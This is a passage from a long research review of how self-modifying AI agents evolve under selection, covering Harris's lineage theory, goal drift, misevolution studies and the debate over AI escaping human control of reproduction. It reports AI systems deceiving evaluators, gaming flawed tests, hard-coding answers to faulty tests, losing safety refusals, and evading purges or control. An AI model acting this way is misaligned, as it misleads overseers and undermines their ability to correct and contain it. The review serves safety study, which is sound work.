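The bias helped most when the target was simplest, and it usually slowed the search when the target was random. It also slowed the search for a network of signals in living cells, which took 1,722 draws with the bias and 1,223 without it. When the researchers confined each mutation to a small block of the table, the biased search took 979 draws.

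The bias could also trap the search. Once a simple pattern had appeared, later mutations tended to keep it even if it was wrong. From a table of all zeros, the chance of drawing anything else was less than nine in a million. When mutations changed one cell at a time, the biased search failed to reach the grid in 45 of 100 runs, while the ordinary search never failed. The failures stopped when the researchers prevented the search from drawing the same rejected table twice. The biased search then needed 163 draws, and the ordinary one needed 216.

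Hernández-Orozco and colleagues counted only draws in these figures. They left out the calculation of the biased probabilities, although it was the most demanding part of the process. One of their larger experiments took over 12 days on a single processor core.

### Replacing the mutation matrix with a tree

In these models, the rules for changing an organism come from outside it. The theory that Harris published in April 2026 lets each program determine what its descendants are like. It starts from a standard biological model with a fixed list of types:

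$$\mathbf{y}(t+1)=\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{y}(t),\qquad \mathbf{A}=\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{F}$$

- $\mathbf{y}(t)$ lists how many organisms of each type there are in generation $t$.
- $\mathbf{F}$ is a diagonal matrix that contains each type's fitness.
- $\mathbf{Q}$ contains the mutation probabilities, with $Q_{nm}$ the chance that an offspring of type $m$ is of type $n$.

For example, suppose type 1 has fitness 1, type 2 has fitness 2, and a tenth of each type's offspring mutate into the other type. Then

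$$\mathbf{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

If there are 100 organisms of each type, the next generation has 110 of type 1 and 190 of type 2. Whatever mix it started with, the population eventually settles at about 82% type 2, because selection favours type 2 but mutation keeps producing type 1. Its mean fitness settles at 1.82.

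Harris argues that self-designing AI systems won't settle down like this, because they could keep producing programs that have never existed before. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. The theory therefore replaces the fixed list with an infinite tree that starts from one program. Each branch leads from a parent to a program it might design, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. The programs determine $\mathbf{Q}$, while people determine $\mathbf{F}$ by deciding how much computation to give each program's descendants.

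Fitness doesn't have to rise in such a tree. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its designer, fitness falls toward zero. Selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one kind of program to choose from. This is the reverse of guided variation, where a uniform population improves without selection.

### Lineage exponents and takeover

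To predict which programs will have lasting descendants, Harris uses the long-run growth rate of their lineages. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one copy. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

Each generation multiplies a lineage's size by its mean fitness, so the lineage's average growth factor per generation is the geometric mean of those fitness values. Suppose one lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, while another's is always 2.2. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but its geometric mean is 2. After ten generations it has 1,024 members for each founder, compared with about 2,656 for the second.

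The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade score is also based on a program's descendants, but it uses their test results so far instead of their future growth. A lineage exponent depends on what happens indefinitely far ahead, so no one can measure it directly. The exponent can't increase from parent to descendant, because the parent's lineage includes all of the descendant's offspring.

Some lineages never settle on one growth rate. For example, their fitness might switch between 1 and 2, with each stay much longer than the one before. Harris therefore defines an upper and a lower exponent, the limits between which the average growth rate keeps moving.

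The takeover criterion applies when the programs fall into two groups, S and T. If the lower exponent of S is greater than the upper exponent of T, then S eventually makes up almost the whole population. To see why, choose two numbers $a$ and $b$ between these exponents, with $a<b$. After enough time, T has at most $a^t$ members and S has at least $b^t$, so T's share is no more than

$$\frac{1}{1+(b/a)^t}.$$

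If $a$ is 1.9 and $b$ is 2, this limit is about 0.6% at generation 100, so a small difference in long-run growth is enough for one lineage to drive out the other. If the exponents are equal, they don't determine the outcome. For example, a lineage with constant fitness 1 drives out one whose fitness in generation $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, although both have an exponent of 1.

### A worked example with two kinds of children

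In one of Harris's examples, every program has two kinds of children, equally common, one fitter than the parent and the other less fit. The root program has fitness 1. Its children's fitness differs from its own by 1/2, their children's by another 1/4, and so on, with the difference halving each time. The second generation then contains four programs:

| Changes from the root | Fitness | Share of population | Lineage exponent |
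|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |

The shares reflect selection in the previous generation, when one type of parent had fitness 0.5 and the other 1.5. Each exponent is the highest fitness that the program's descendants can approach. The "up, down" program is fitter than the root, but its descendants can gain only 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on. They therefore stay below 1.5, and the lineage eventually dies out.

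In the next generation, the children of the "up, up" program make up 52.5% of the population, and mean fitness rises from 1.25 to 1.45. The mean keeps rising toward 2, which no program reaches. Only programs whose ancestors all took the upward branch have descendants that last. The average child is exactly as fit as its parent, so all the improvement comes from selection among the branches.

### Preserving fitness and locking it in

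Most trees are not so orderly, so Harris looks for conditions that make fitness rise. One is η-preservation, which requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a child as fit as itself. Under this condition, the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is at least $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the highest fitness that programs in the tree can reach or approach. This bound may be far below $f^*$. If η is 0.1 and $f^*$ is 2, the bound is 0.2.

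Under η-preservation, mean fitness can also go up and down forever. Harris shows this with a main line of programs that all have fitness 1. With η set to 1/2, half of each program's offspring continue the main line. The other half start side branches, whose programs have fitness 0 or 0.5 depending on whether the generation is even or odd. Half of the offspring of a program with fitness 0.5 also have fitness 0.5, and the rest have fitness 0. The population's mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625, although programs with fitness 1 are always present.

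The stronger condition, η-locking, prevents this loss. It requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness then converges to $f^*$, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to $f^*$.

The proof uses the takeover criterion. Suppose $f^*$ is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked programs with fitness above 1.9. They multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. The rest of the population can't grow that fast:

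- Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less leave at most 1.9 offspring each, on average.
- Unlocked programs with higher fitness leave at most 2, but at least a tenth of these are locked copies that join the first group. At most 1.8 remain.

The locked programs with fitness above 1.9 therefore take over. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2, so mean fitness must approach 2.

The population ends up consisting almost entirely of programs that have stopped changing. In Hintze's experiments, mutations that switched off further mutation similarly spread through populations that had barely begun to solve their task. In Harris's model, the search continues because the equations allow a type's numbers to shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. In a real population of 100 programs, unchanging copies could eliminate all the others before any of those others found a better design. The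 theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

In a small population, an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's may preserve good programs more safely, because copies of those programs can't fill every place.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees less. Mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values at some times, but a large share of the population can still repeatedly have zero fitness. This happens if each new leader is so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring, including many failures, vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies. Harris leaves open whether mean fitness can also keep returning to low values.

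### When deception earns a reward

A population that reaches its highest possible fitness isn't necessarily useful to people. Harris considers what happens when people judge the programs and can be misled. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

$f_C$ is the part of fitness that comes from genuine capability, and $f_D$ is the part that comes from deceiving the evaluators. The model assumes that the two evolve independently, so every level of capability can occur with every level of deception. With η-locking and limited fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

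For instance, if capability can contribute up to 10 points to fitness and deception up to 3, the highest total is 13. A population that stayed at 2 points for deception could reach only 12, but locking ensures that mean fitness approaches 13. Selection therefore increases deception even when it also increases capability, whether or not the programs intend to deceive anyone.

The result depends on capability and deception being independent. If every point gained through deception required giving up two points of capability, selection would favour honest programs. If the same skills improved both, deception could increase faster than the model suggests. The theory provides no basis for judging which is more realistic.

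Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still exploit flaws in an automatic test, as one did in the experiments by Oved and colleagues. Objective tests also can't reward qualities that no one knows how to measure.

Even if fitness matches usefulness on average, rare failures can matter. Harris proves that expected usefulness converges along with fitness if the average usefulness of programs at each fitness level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. The proof doesn't cover cases where a single bad program could cause unlimited harm.

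### How well the assumptions fit real systems

Harris's equations assume that the rest of the population does not affect a program's fitness or its choice of descendants. This rules out programs that communicate, form alliances or learn from each other's code. The Mendel Gödel Machine breaks this assumption when a failing agent adapts a method from another lineage. FunSearch also breaks it by showing the language model two parent programs at once. The future of one lineage depends on which others exist, so a program no longer has a lineage exponent of its own.

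The rule for choosing parents can have the same effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of reproducing falls with each working child it has, so a locked copy wouldn't keep the constant fitness that the theorem requires.

The model also leaves out how programs and their evaluators adapt to each other. People might learn to recognize a trick and stop rewarding it, which would lower the fitness of every locked copy that used it. Programs might then design descendants with new tricks. Harris's result for deception covers only evaluators whose standards never change, so it can't predict whether programs would keep deceiving evaluators who adapt.

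The assumption that lineages never revisit a program conflicts with the experiments by Gurkan and colleagues, in which language models often returned to earlier programs. Lineage exponents and the locking theorem still apply if we treat each return to a program as a new point on the tree, defined by the program and its ancestry. But the tree may then consist of the same few programs repeated, and $f^*$ can't exceed the fitness of the best of them. Locking makes a population keep the best design its editors can reach without helping them reach better ones.

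The older model with a fixed list of types may be more useful for editors that keep returning to a few forms. Researchers could estimate its mutation probabilities by editing each form many times and counting the results. They would also have to check for fixed cycles, which can keep a population from ever settling.

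## Whether goal drift becomes more predictable

A language model that repeatedly produces the same few forms of code when it edits agents may also shift their goals in the same direction each time. If it does, researchers could measure this tendency and forecast how a lineage's goals will change. But the model's tendencies are only one cause of goal drift, and most of the relevant experiments measure unsafe behaviour, which can change without any change in goals.

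### Three sources of goal drift

What a lineage's programs pursue can change for three reasons:

- **Chance.** If a goal doesn't affect which programs reproduce, random changes to it can accumulate, much as they did in the unselected story and facts that Hintze's lineages carried.
- **Editor bias.** The editor may tend to push the goal one way, whatever this does to the score. For example, a language model that rewrites an agent's instructions might make them slightly more cautious each time.
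- **Selection for a flawed score.** If programs can score well by doing something other than what their designers wanted, selection favours the programs that do it. Harris's result on deception is an example.

In the Price equation, a flawed score affects the selection term, and editor bias affects the transmission term. The two terms sum to the expected change, but real lineages depart from it by chance.

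To test goals separately from the score, researchers could give agents a task in which the highest-scoring action is not what the user asked for, and record how often the agents take it. They could then separate the three sources by running many copies of the same lineage:

| Source | Runs to compare | What the source would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Copies without selection | The copies spread apart, but their average stays put |
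| Editor bias | Copies without selection | The average moves |
| Flawed score | Copies with and without selection | Selection moves the average further, and correcting the score removes the difference |

The last comparison is imperfect because selection also changes which programs the editor sees, and the editor may treat those programs differently.

In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) used a similar design to study random mutation in Avida. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor for about 66,000 generations. Fitness rose in all ten. Selection affected genome length only weakly. Length ended slightly higher in seven populations and slightly lower in three, and it often changed direction. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

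The researchers then took a program from each population at three points in its history and used each program to start ten new populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600 populations. The average change from founders to descendants measured adaptation. Differences among populations with the same founder measured chance, and differences between founders measured history.

Genome length depended mostly on chance and history. In the populations with the longest past, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did when the new environment still rewarded the old functions along with new ones. When it rewarded only new functions, adaptation mattered more, even in those populations. A forecast of goal drift might therefore need to consider a lineage's past as well as its current rewards.

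### When bias outgrows chance

A simple model shows how long an editor's bias takes to become visible. Let $x$ be a number that describes some unselected goal, such as how much risk an agent is willing to take. In each generation, an edit adds a fixed bias $b$ and some random noise of typical size $s$. After $t$ generations,

$$x_t = x_0 + bt + s(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t),$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bias adds up to $bt$. The noise partly cancels itself out, so its typical total is only $s\sqrt{t}$. The two are equal when

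$$t = \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2.$$

With invented values of $b = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, this takes 100 generations. The last column below assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.

| Generation | Total bias | Typical total noise | Chance that a lineage has moved in the direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 98% |

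A Darwin Gödel Machine run produced only 80 agents, so a bias of this size would be almost impossible to see in any one of its lineages. But researchers can average over $n$ lineages, which reduces the typical error to $s\sqrt{t/n}$. The bias is then as easy to detect in 100 lineages after one generation as in one lineage after 100 generations. Measuring it with an error half its size would take 400 edits, which could all be single edits to separate copies of the same agent.

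Directed edits make drift more predictable only if they increase the bias by a larger factor than the noise. A language model can change far more of a program in one edit than a random mutation does, so it may increase both. If both become ten times as large, the bias still takes 100 generations to catch up with the noise, and each lineage has moved ten times as far by then. If the bias becomes ten times as large and the noise only doubles, the bias catches up in four generations.

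An editor with an attractor would be easier to forecast. Suppose each edit moves $x$ a fraction $a$ of the way toward a favoured value and then adds the noise. The spread among lineages stops growing once it reaches

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-(1-a)^2}}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, lineages end up about 2.3 from the favoured value, wherever they began. With noise alone, they would typically be 10 from their starting point after 100 generations and would still be spreading out.

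### How random mutation exploits a test

Selection can favor programs that do well on a flawed score even when the editor doesn't understand the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a case in Avida. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs become robust to mutation without letting them become faster. He set the system to test each mutant in isolation and remove any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise.

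Ofria found that the isolated test always used the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test didn't detect how quickly they copied themselves in the normal environment.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Copying speeds still rose, though more slowly, because some programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

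Evolved software repairs exploited tests in similar ways. GenProg, which evolves fixes for faulty programs, once had to repair one that sorted numbers. The tests checked only that no number in the output was out of order, and the repaired program passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. More recently, an agent gamed its score in the Darwin Gödel Machine run mentioned earlier.

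Researchers collected these anecdotes because the results were surprising, so the anecdotes can't show how often such results occur. They do show that if a test has a flaw that mutation can reach, selection will probably find it, but even the test's designer may not predict how. A language model might exploit more familiar flaws, which would be easier to anticipate. It might also find flaws sooner, especially if it can read the scoring code.

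### Safety before and after self-evolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results, and looks for it in agents' models, memories, tools and workflows.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
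| Model (Absolute-Zero Coder, 7 billion parameters) | Refused requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model (SEAgent) | Completed unsafe computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Carried out such requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refused requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Carried out such requests | 54.4% | 83.1% |

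In Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. The researchers tested four such models on three general safety benchmarks. All 12 scores fell, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

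A decline in every model looks like a consistent bias, but the researchers didn't compare self-training with an equal amount of other training. They suggest that the safety training these models receive is shallow and wears off easily. If so, many kinds of further training might have the same effect.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by focusing on its recent failures, changed less consistently. After self-training, its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 18% to 71% when the tasks involved phishing websites, but fell from 44% to 12.5% when they involved CAPTCHAs.

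**Memory.** SE-Agent worked on software repairs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Afterwards, it refused roughly half as many malicious requests as before. Its language model stayed the same, so the notes alone caused the drop.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories in which a questionable action had earned good ratings. One set led a customer service agent to offer refunds that nobody had requested. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose such actions in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. The experiment shows how easily past ratings can mislead an agent, but because the researchers wrote the memories, it doesn't show how often agents collect misleading ratings on their own.

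The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each test had only ten questions, but the pattern was very different from the gradual decline under self-training.

In 25 cases, agents built a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar but riskier one. For example, an agent that built a tool to unpack archives might then be given an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of these second tasks ended unsafely. When the researchers asked agents to turn public software containing hidden malicious code into tools, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. These failures are serious, but overlooking a security flaw doesn't necessarily mean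 an agent's goals have changed.

AFlow searched for a better way to organize an agent's work, selecting for coding performance over 20 iterations. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one when the request was malicious. Selection for coding therefore changed how the system handled malicious requests, although the score didn't measure this. The researchers tested only one final workflow, so another search might have had a different side effect.

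Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64%.

Unsafe memories may be easier to reverse than unsafe weights, since an operator can delete them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded much less often when researchers removed memories that had evolved in an unsafe direction. But memories can spread before anyone checks them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how a self-improving agent can save an unsafe success as a reusable skill. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that selection can eliminate safety tools from an agent's collection. This could happen if, for example, a security check slows the agent down and the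 score rewards only finished tasks.

### Later models and safer self-edits

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study that gave 11 newer models the same kinds of misleading memories and measured how often each model responded unsafely in four fields. The table gives the ranges for ten of the models.

| Field | Unsafe responses without the memories | Unsafe responses with the memories |
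|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

The remaining model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without the memories. The unsafe rate rose in 39 of the 44 combinations of model and field, stayed the same in five and fell in none. The direction of change was therefore highly repeatable, but the researchers had built it into the memories. These results suggest that someone who reads an agent's memories could often predict which way they will shift its behavior, but they don't show which memories an agent will accumulate.

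The effects of a safety reminder were harder to predict. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. For Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS, unsafe responses in sales increased from 80% to 100%. The effects of reminders about tools varied just as much. Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of software with hidden malicious code fell from 95% to 3%, while Seed-OSS still accepted 89%.

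The follow-up also tested agents that rewrote their own instructions, and these became slightly safer. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent could edit its core instructions, stored in a "SOUL" file, in response to what it read. Some models hardly changed this file, while MiniMax-M2.1 edited it often. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left them unchanged.

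The researchers then took a file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten and gave it to agents running four different models. They tested these agents with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with the original file | With the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
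| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness. The evidence is thin, because the test used one rewritten file and two of the four differences involved the same attack. Still, self-edits based on experience don't always make agents less safe, and predicting whether they will make agents more or less safe requires knowing what the agents will encounter.

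### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other's work, so a change in behaviour can spread without reproduction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically for the faulty test's input to pass that test.

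Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, its agents cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

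Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The response varied with the model:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

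Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record showed that it had failed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. Agents seem to treat a recorded acceptance partly as permission, but they also learn from the code how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating.

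An evolutionary system that puts a successful cheat and its score in a language model's prompt presents the cheat much as Vaid's record did. The model might then copy the method into other lineages, so its bias as the editor would add to the selection for a flawed score. Vaid's experiments didn't include an evolving population, so this is a conjecture.

Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Little of the increase carried over through the notes, which suggests that a lineage could lose such a habit if its members inherited only short summaries.

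Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and the record didn't label any work as accepted. On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Copying can't explain all the cheating, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat.

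Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in these networks to 12% after three rounds. Timing mattered in smaller teams, where 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating therefore depended on the task as well as on the agents and how they were connected.

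### The case for predictability

When conditions stay fixed, changes often go in the same direction. Safety fell in all 12 comparisons of self-trained models, and misleading memories made 10 of 11 newer models less safe. Language models also tend to return to the same few forms of code, and warriors from separate Core War runs grew more alike in behaviour.

*Mutation Without Variation* gives some evidence that such habits are stable enough to measure. The models that explored most under one of its four instructions tended to explore most under the others. The average number of forms also differed clearly between instructions, with little uncertainty after 30 repeated chains. Individual chains could still differ considerably, because with 30 chains the typical difference between one chain and the average is about five times the standard error of the average. The experiment also measured the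 structure of code, which may reveal little about a program's goals.

Random changes can also be biased, which makes the comparison between random mutation and directed self-modification less one-sided. If a mutation operator deletes sentences from an agent's instructions at random, the agent can easily lose a restriction but is very unlikely to regain it. Similarly, the facts in Hintze's lineage that were not under selection were more likely to become wrong than to recover. Random mutation may therefore make it predictable that an unselected goal will be lost, but not which part will disappear first or what will replace it.

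### The case against it

An editor's biases can change with its circumstances. Instructions that seem to mean the same thing produced very different amounts of variety in chains of edits, and one safety reminder had opposite effects on different models. This is a particular problem for self-modifying agents because they can rewrite the instructions that guide their next edits, so a bias measured in the first generation may no longer apply in the tenth.

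A single edit can also change many things at once. AFlow's combining step helped with coding but also made the system more harmful when it received malicious requests. To forecast such side effects, researchers would have to think of the right trait and measure it before the search began.

Large, rare changes also make forecasts for individual lineages unreliable. Suppose that 99% of edits leave a goal unchanged and 1% move it by 10 points. The average change is 0.1 per generation, with a standard deviation of about 1, as in the earlier example. After 100 generations, lineages have moved 10 points on average in both cases. But here 37% of lineages haven't moved at all, another 37% have moved 10, and the rest have moved 20 or more. A researcher who knew the bias exactly could predict the average but not whether a particular lineage had changed. The customer service agent that suddenly became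 unsafe at about round 60 looks more like this pattern than like steady drift.

On this evidence, directed edits probably make the average direction of drift easier to predict as long as the editor, its instructions and its surroundings stay the same, but self-modification can change all three.

### A comparison no one seems to have made

No experiment appears to have measured goal drift under both random and model-proposed edits. *Mutation Without Variation* comes closest because it compared both kinds of edit, but it didn't test which goals the programs pursued. The studies of misevolution measured behaviour before and after agents changed themselves, but didn't compare those changes with random edits.

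Such an experiment could adapt the design Bundy and colleagues used. Researchers could start ten lineages from each of ten different agents under each of four conditions, pairing random or model-proposed edits with selection or no selection, for a total of 400 lineages. They would give founders and descendants the same goal test. Before the main runs, they could estimate each editor's bias from single edits and publish a forecast. Vaid similarly recorded a prediction interval for each hypothesis before each experiment.

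The hardest part would be making the random edits comparable to the model's. Random changes to an agent's code would usually break it, and the few surviving agents might be ones whose goals had barely changed. Deleting, copying and reordering whole sentences in an agent's instructions would leave more of the agents working. The researchers would also have to match the size of the two kinds of edit. Otherwise, the model's lineages might drift further simply because each edit changed more.

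## Whether people or the environment do the selecting

In most of the experiments described so far, software written by researchers chose which agents to copy and made the copies. Agents that had to pay for their own computing and copy themselves would face different selection, even if the same language model wrote their edits. Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to evolving this way, and several argued about it in print in 2025 and 2026.

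### The same edit under two kinds of selection

Suppose a language model occasionally adds a routine that saves a second copy of an agent on another computer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would not give the agent more children, because the system chooses parents by their benchmark scores and their number of working children. Among programs that survive by securing their own memory and processor time, the same routine would raise fitness immediately. The model adds the routine equally often in both populations, but the trait's covariance with fitness in the Price equation is about zero in the first and positive in the second.

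People who control copying can also change the score or stop the run. In Harris's model, they decide how much computation each program's descendants get. If programs copy themselves, people can still try to delete them, but deleting them favours the programs that are hardest to delete.

Lo and Zhao model agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them with a designed score and keep the best. If the score has the wrong target, generating more variants only takes the population to that target faster. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly. But the correct behaviour in this model is whatever makes the population grow fastest, which may not be what the developers wanted.

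### The warning about evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) warns that AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution, which are replication, heredity, variation and selection. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra is one of its examples of an ecosystem, although Tierra's programs never left the simulated computer.

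The paper gives several reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than living things. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. They could also take code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages. A language model could identify which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it.

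Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each purge removes 99% of ordinary programs but only half of a rare evasive kind, which starts as one program in a million. Each purge makes the evasive kind 50 times more common relative to the rest, so if it survives the first few purges, it will outnumber the others by about six to one after the fourth. This example assumes that the evasive kind already exists, but a program that can edit itself might also invent a way around the purge.

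The paper therefore recommends keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralized human control, which would have to be "absolute and complete". That would be difficult for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't recall the copies.

### The case that AI is domesticated

The other side of the debate began as a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection that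 includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind.

Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The clearest cases involve small, undirected changes that pass from parents to offspring. AI development is further from these cases because developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from other lineages. Intelligent agents can direct both variation and selection, and Boudry and Friederich consider selection more important. If they are right, replacing random mutation with a language model matters less than who chooses which programs to copy.

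Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as people control their reproduction, and feral if the systems regain that control. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs for aggression. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

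A third possibility is that AI systems escape human control but plan their own evolution, so that neither people nor blind selection determines the outcome. However, lineages with different plans would still compete, and those whose plans produced more surviving copies would spread.

### Whether people can keep control

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry called *Domesticated, not feral*. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the April paper and answers it point by point. One disagreement is over the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the April paper describes as "edging closer" to an ecosystem because its search is open-ended and its agents improve their own coding. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. By the April paper's definition, that makes the system a breeder scenario.

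Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur, which had little effect on how easily they could control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help those systems escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for greater ability have not made them harder to control.

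Chess may be too narrow a comparison. Improving a chess program doesn't make it better at copying itself, but a coding agent needs to run commands, edit files and install software, and it could use the same skills to set up another copy of itself. These skills don't give the agent a motive to copy itself, which is Boudry's main point, but they do mean that fewer other changes would be needed for it to start doing so.

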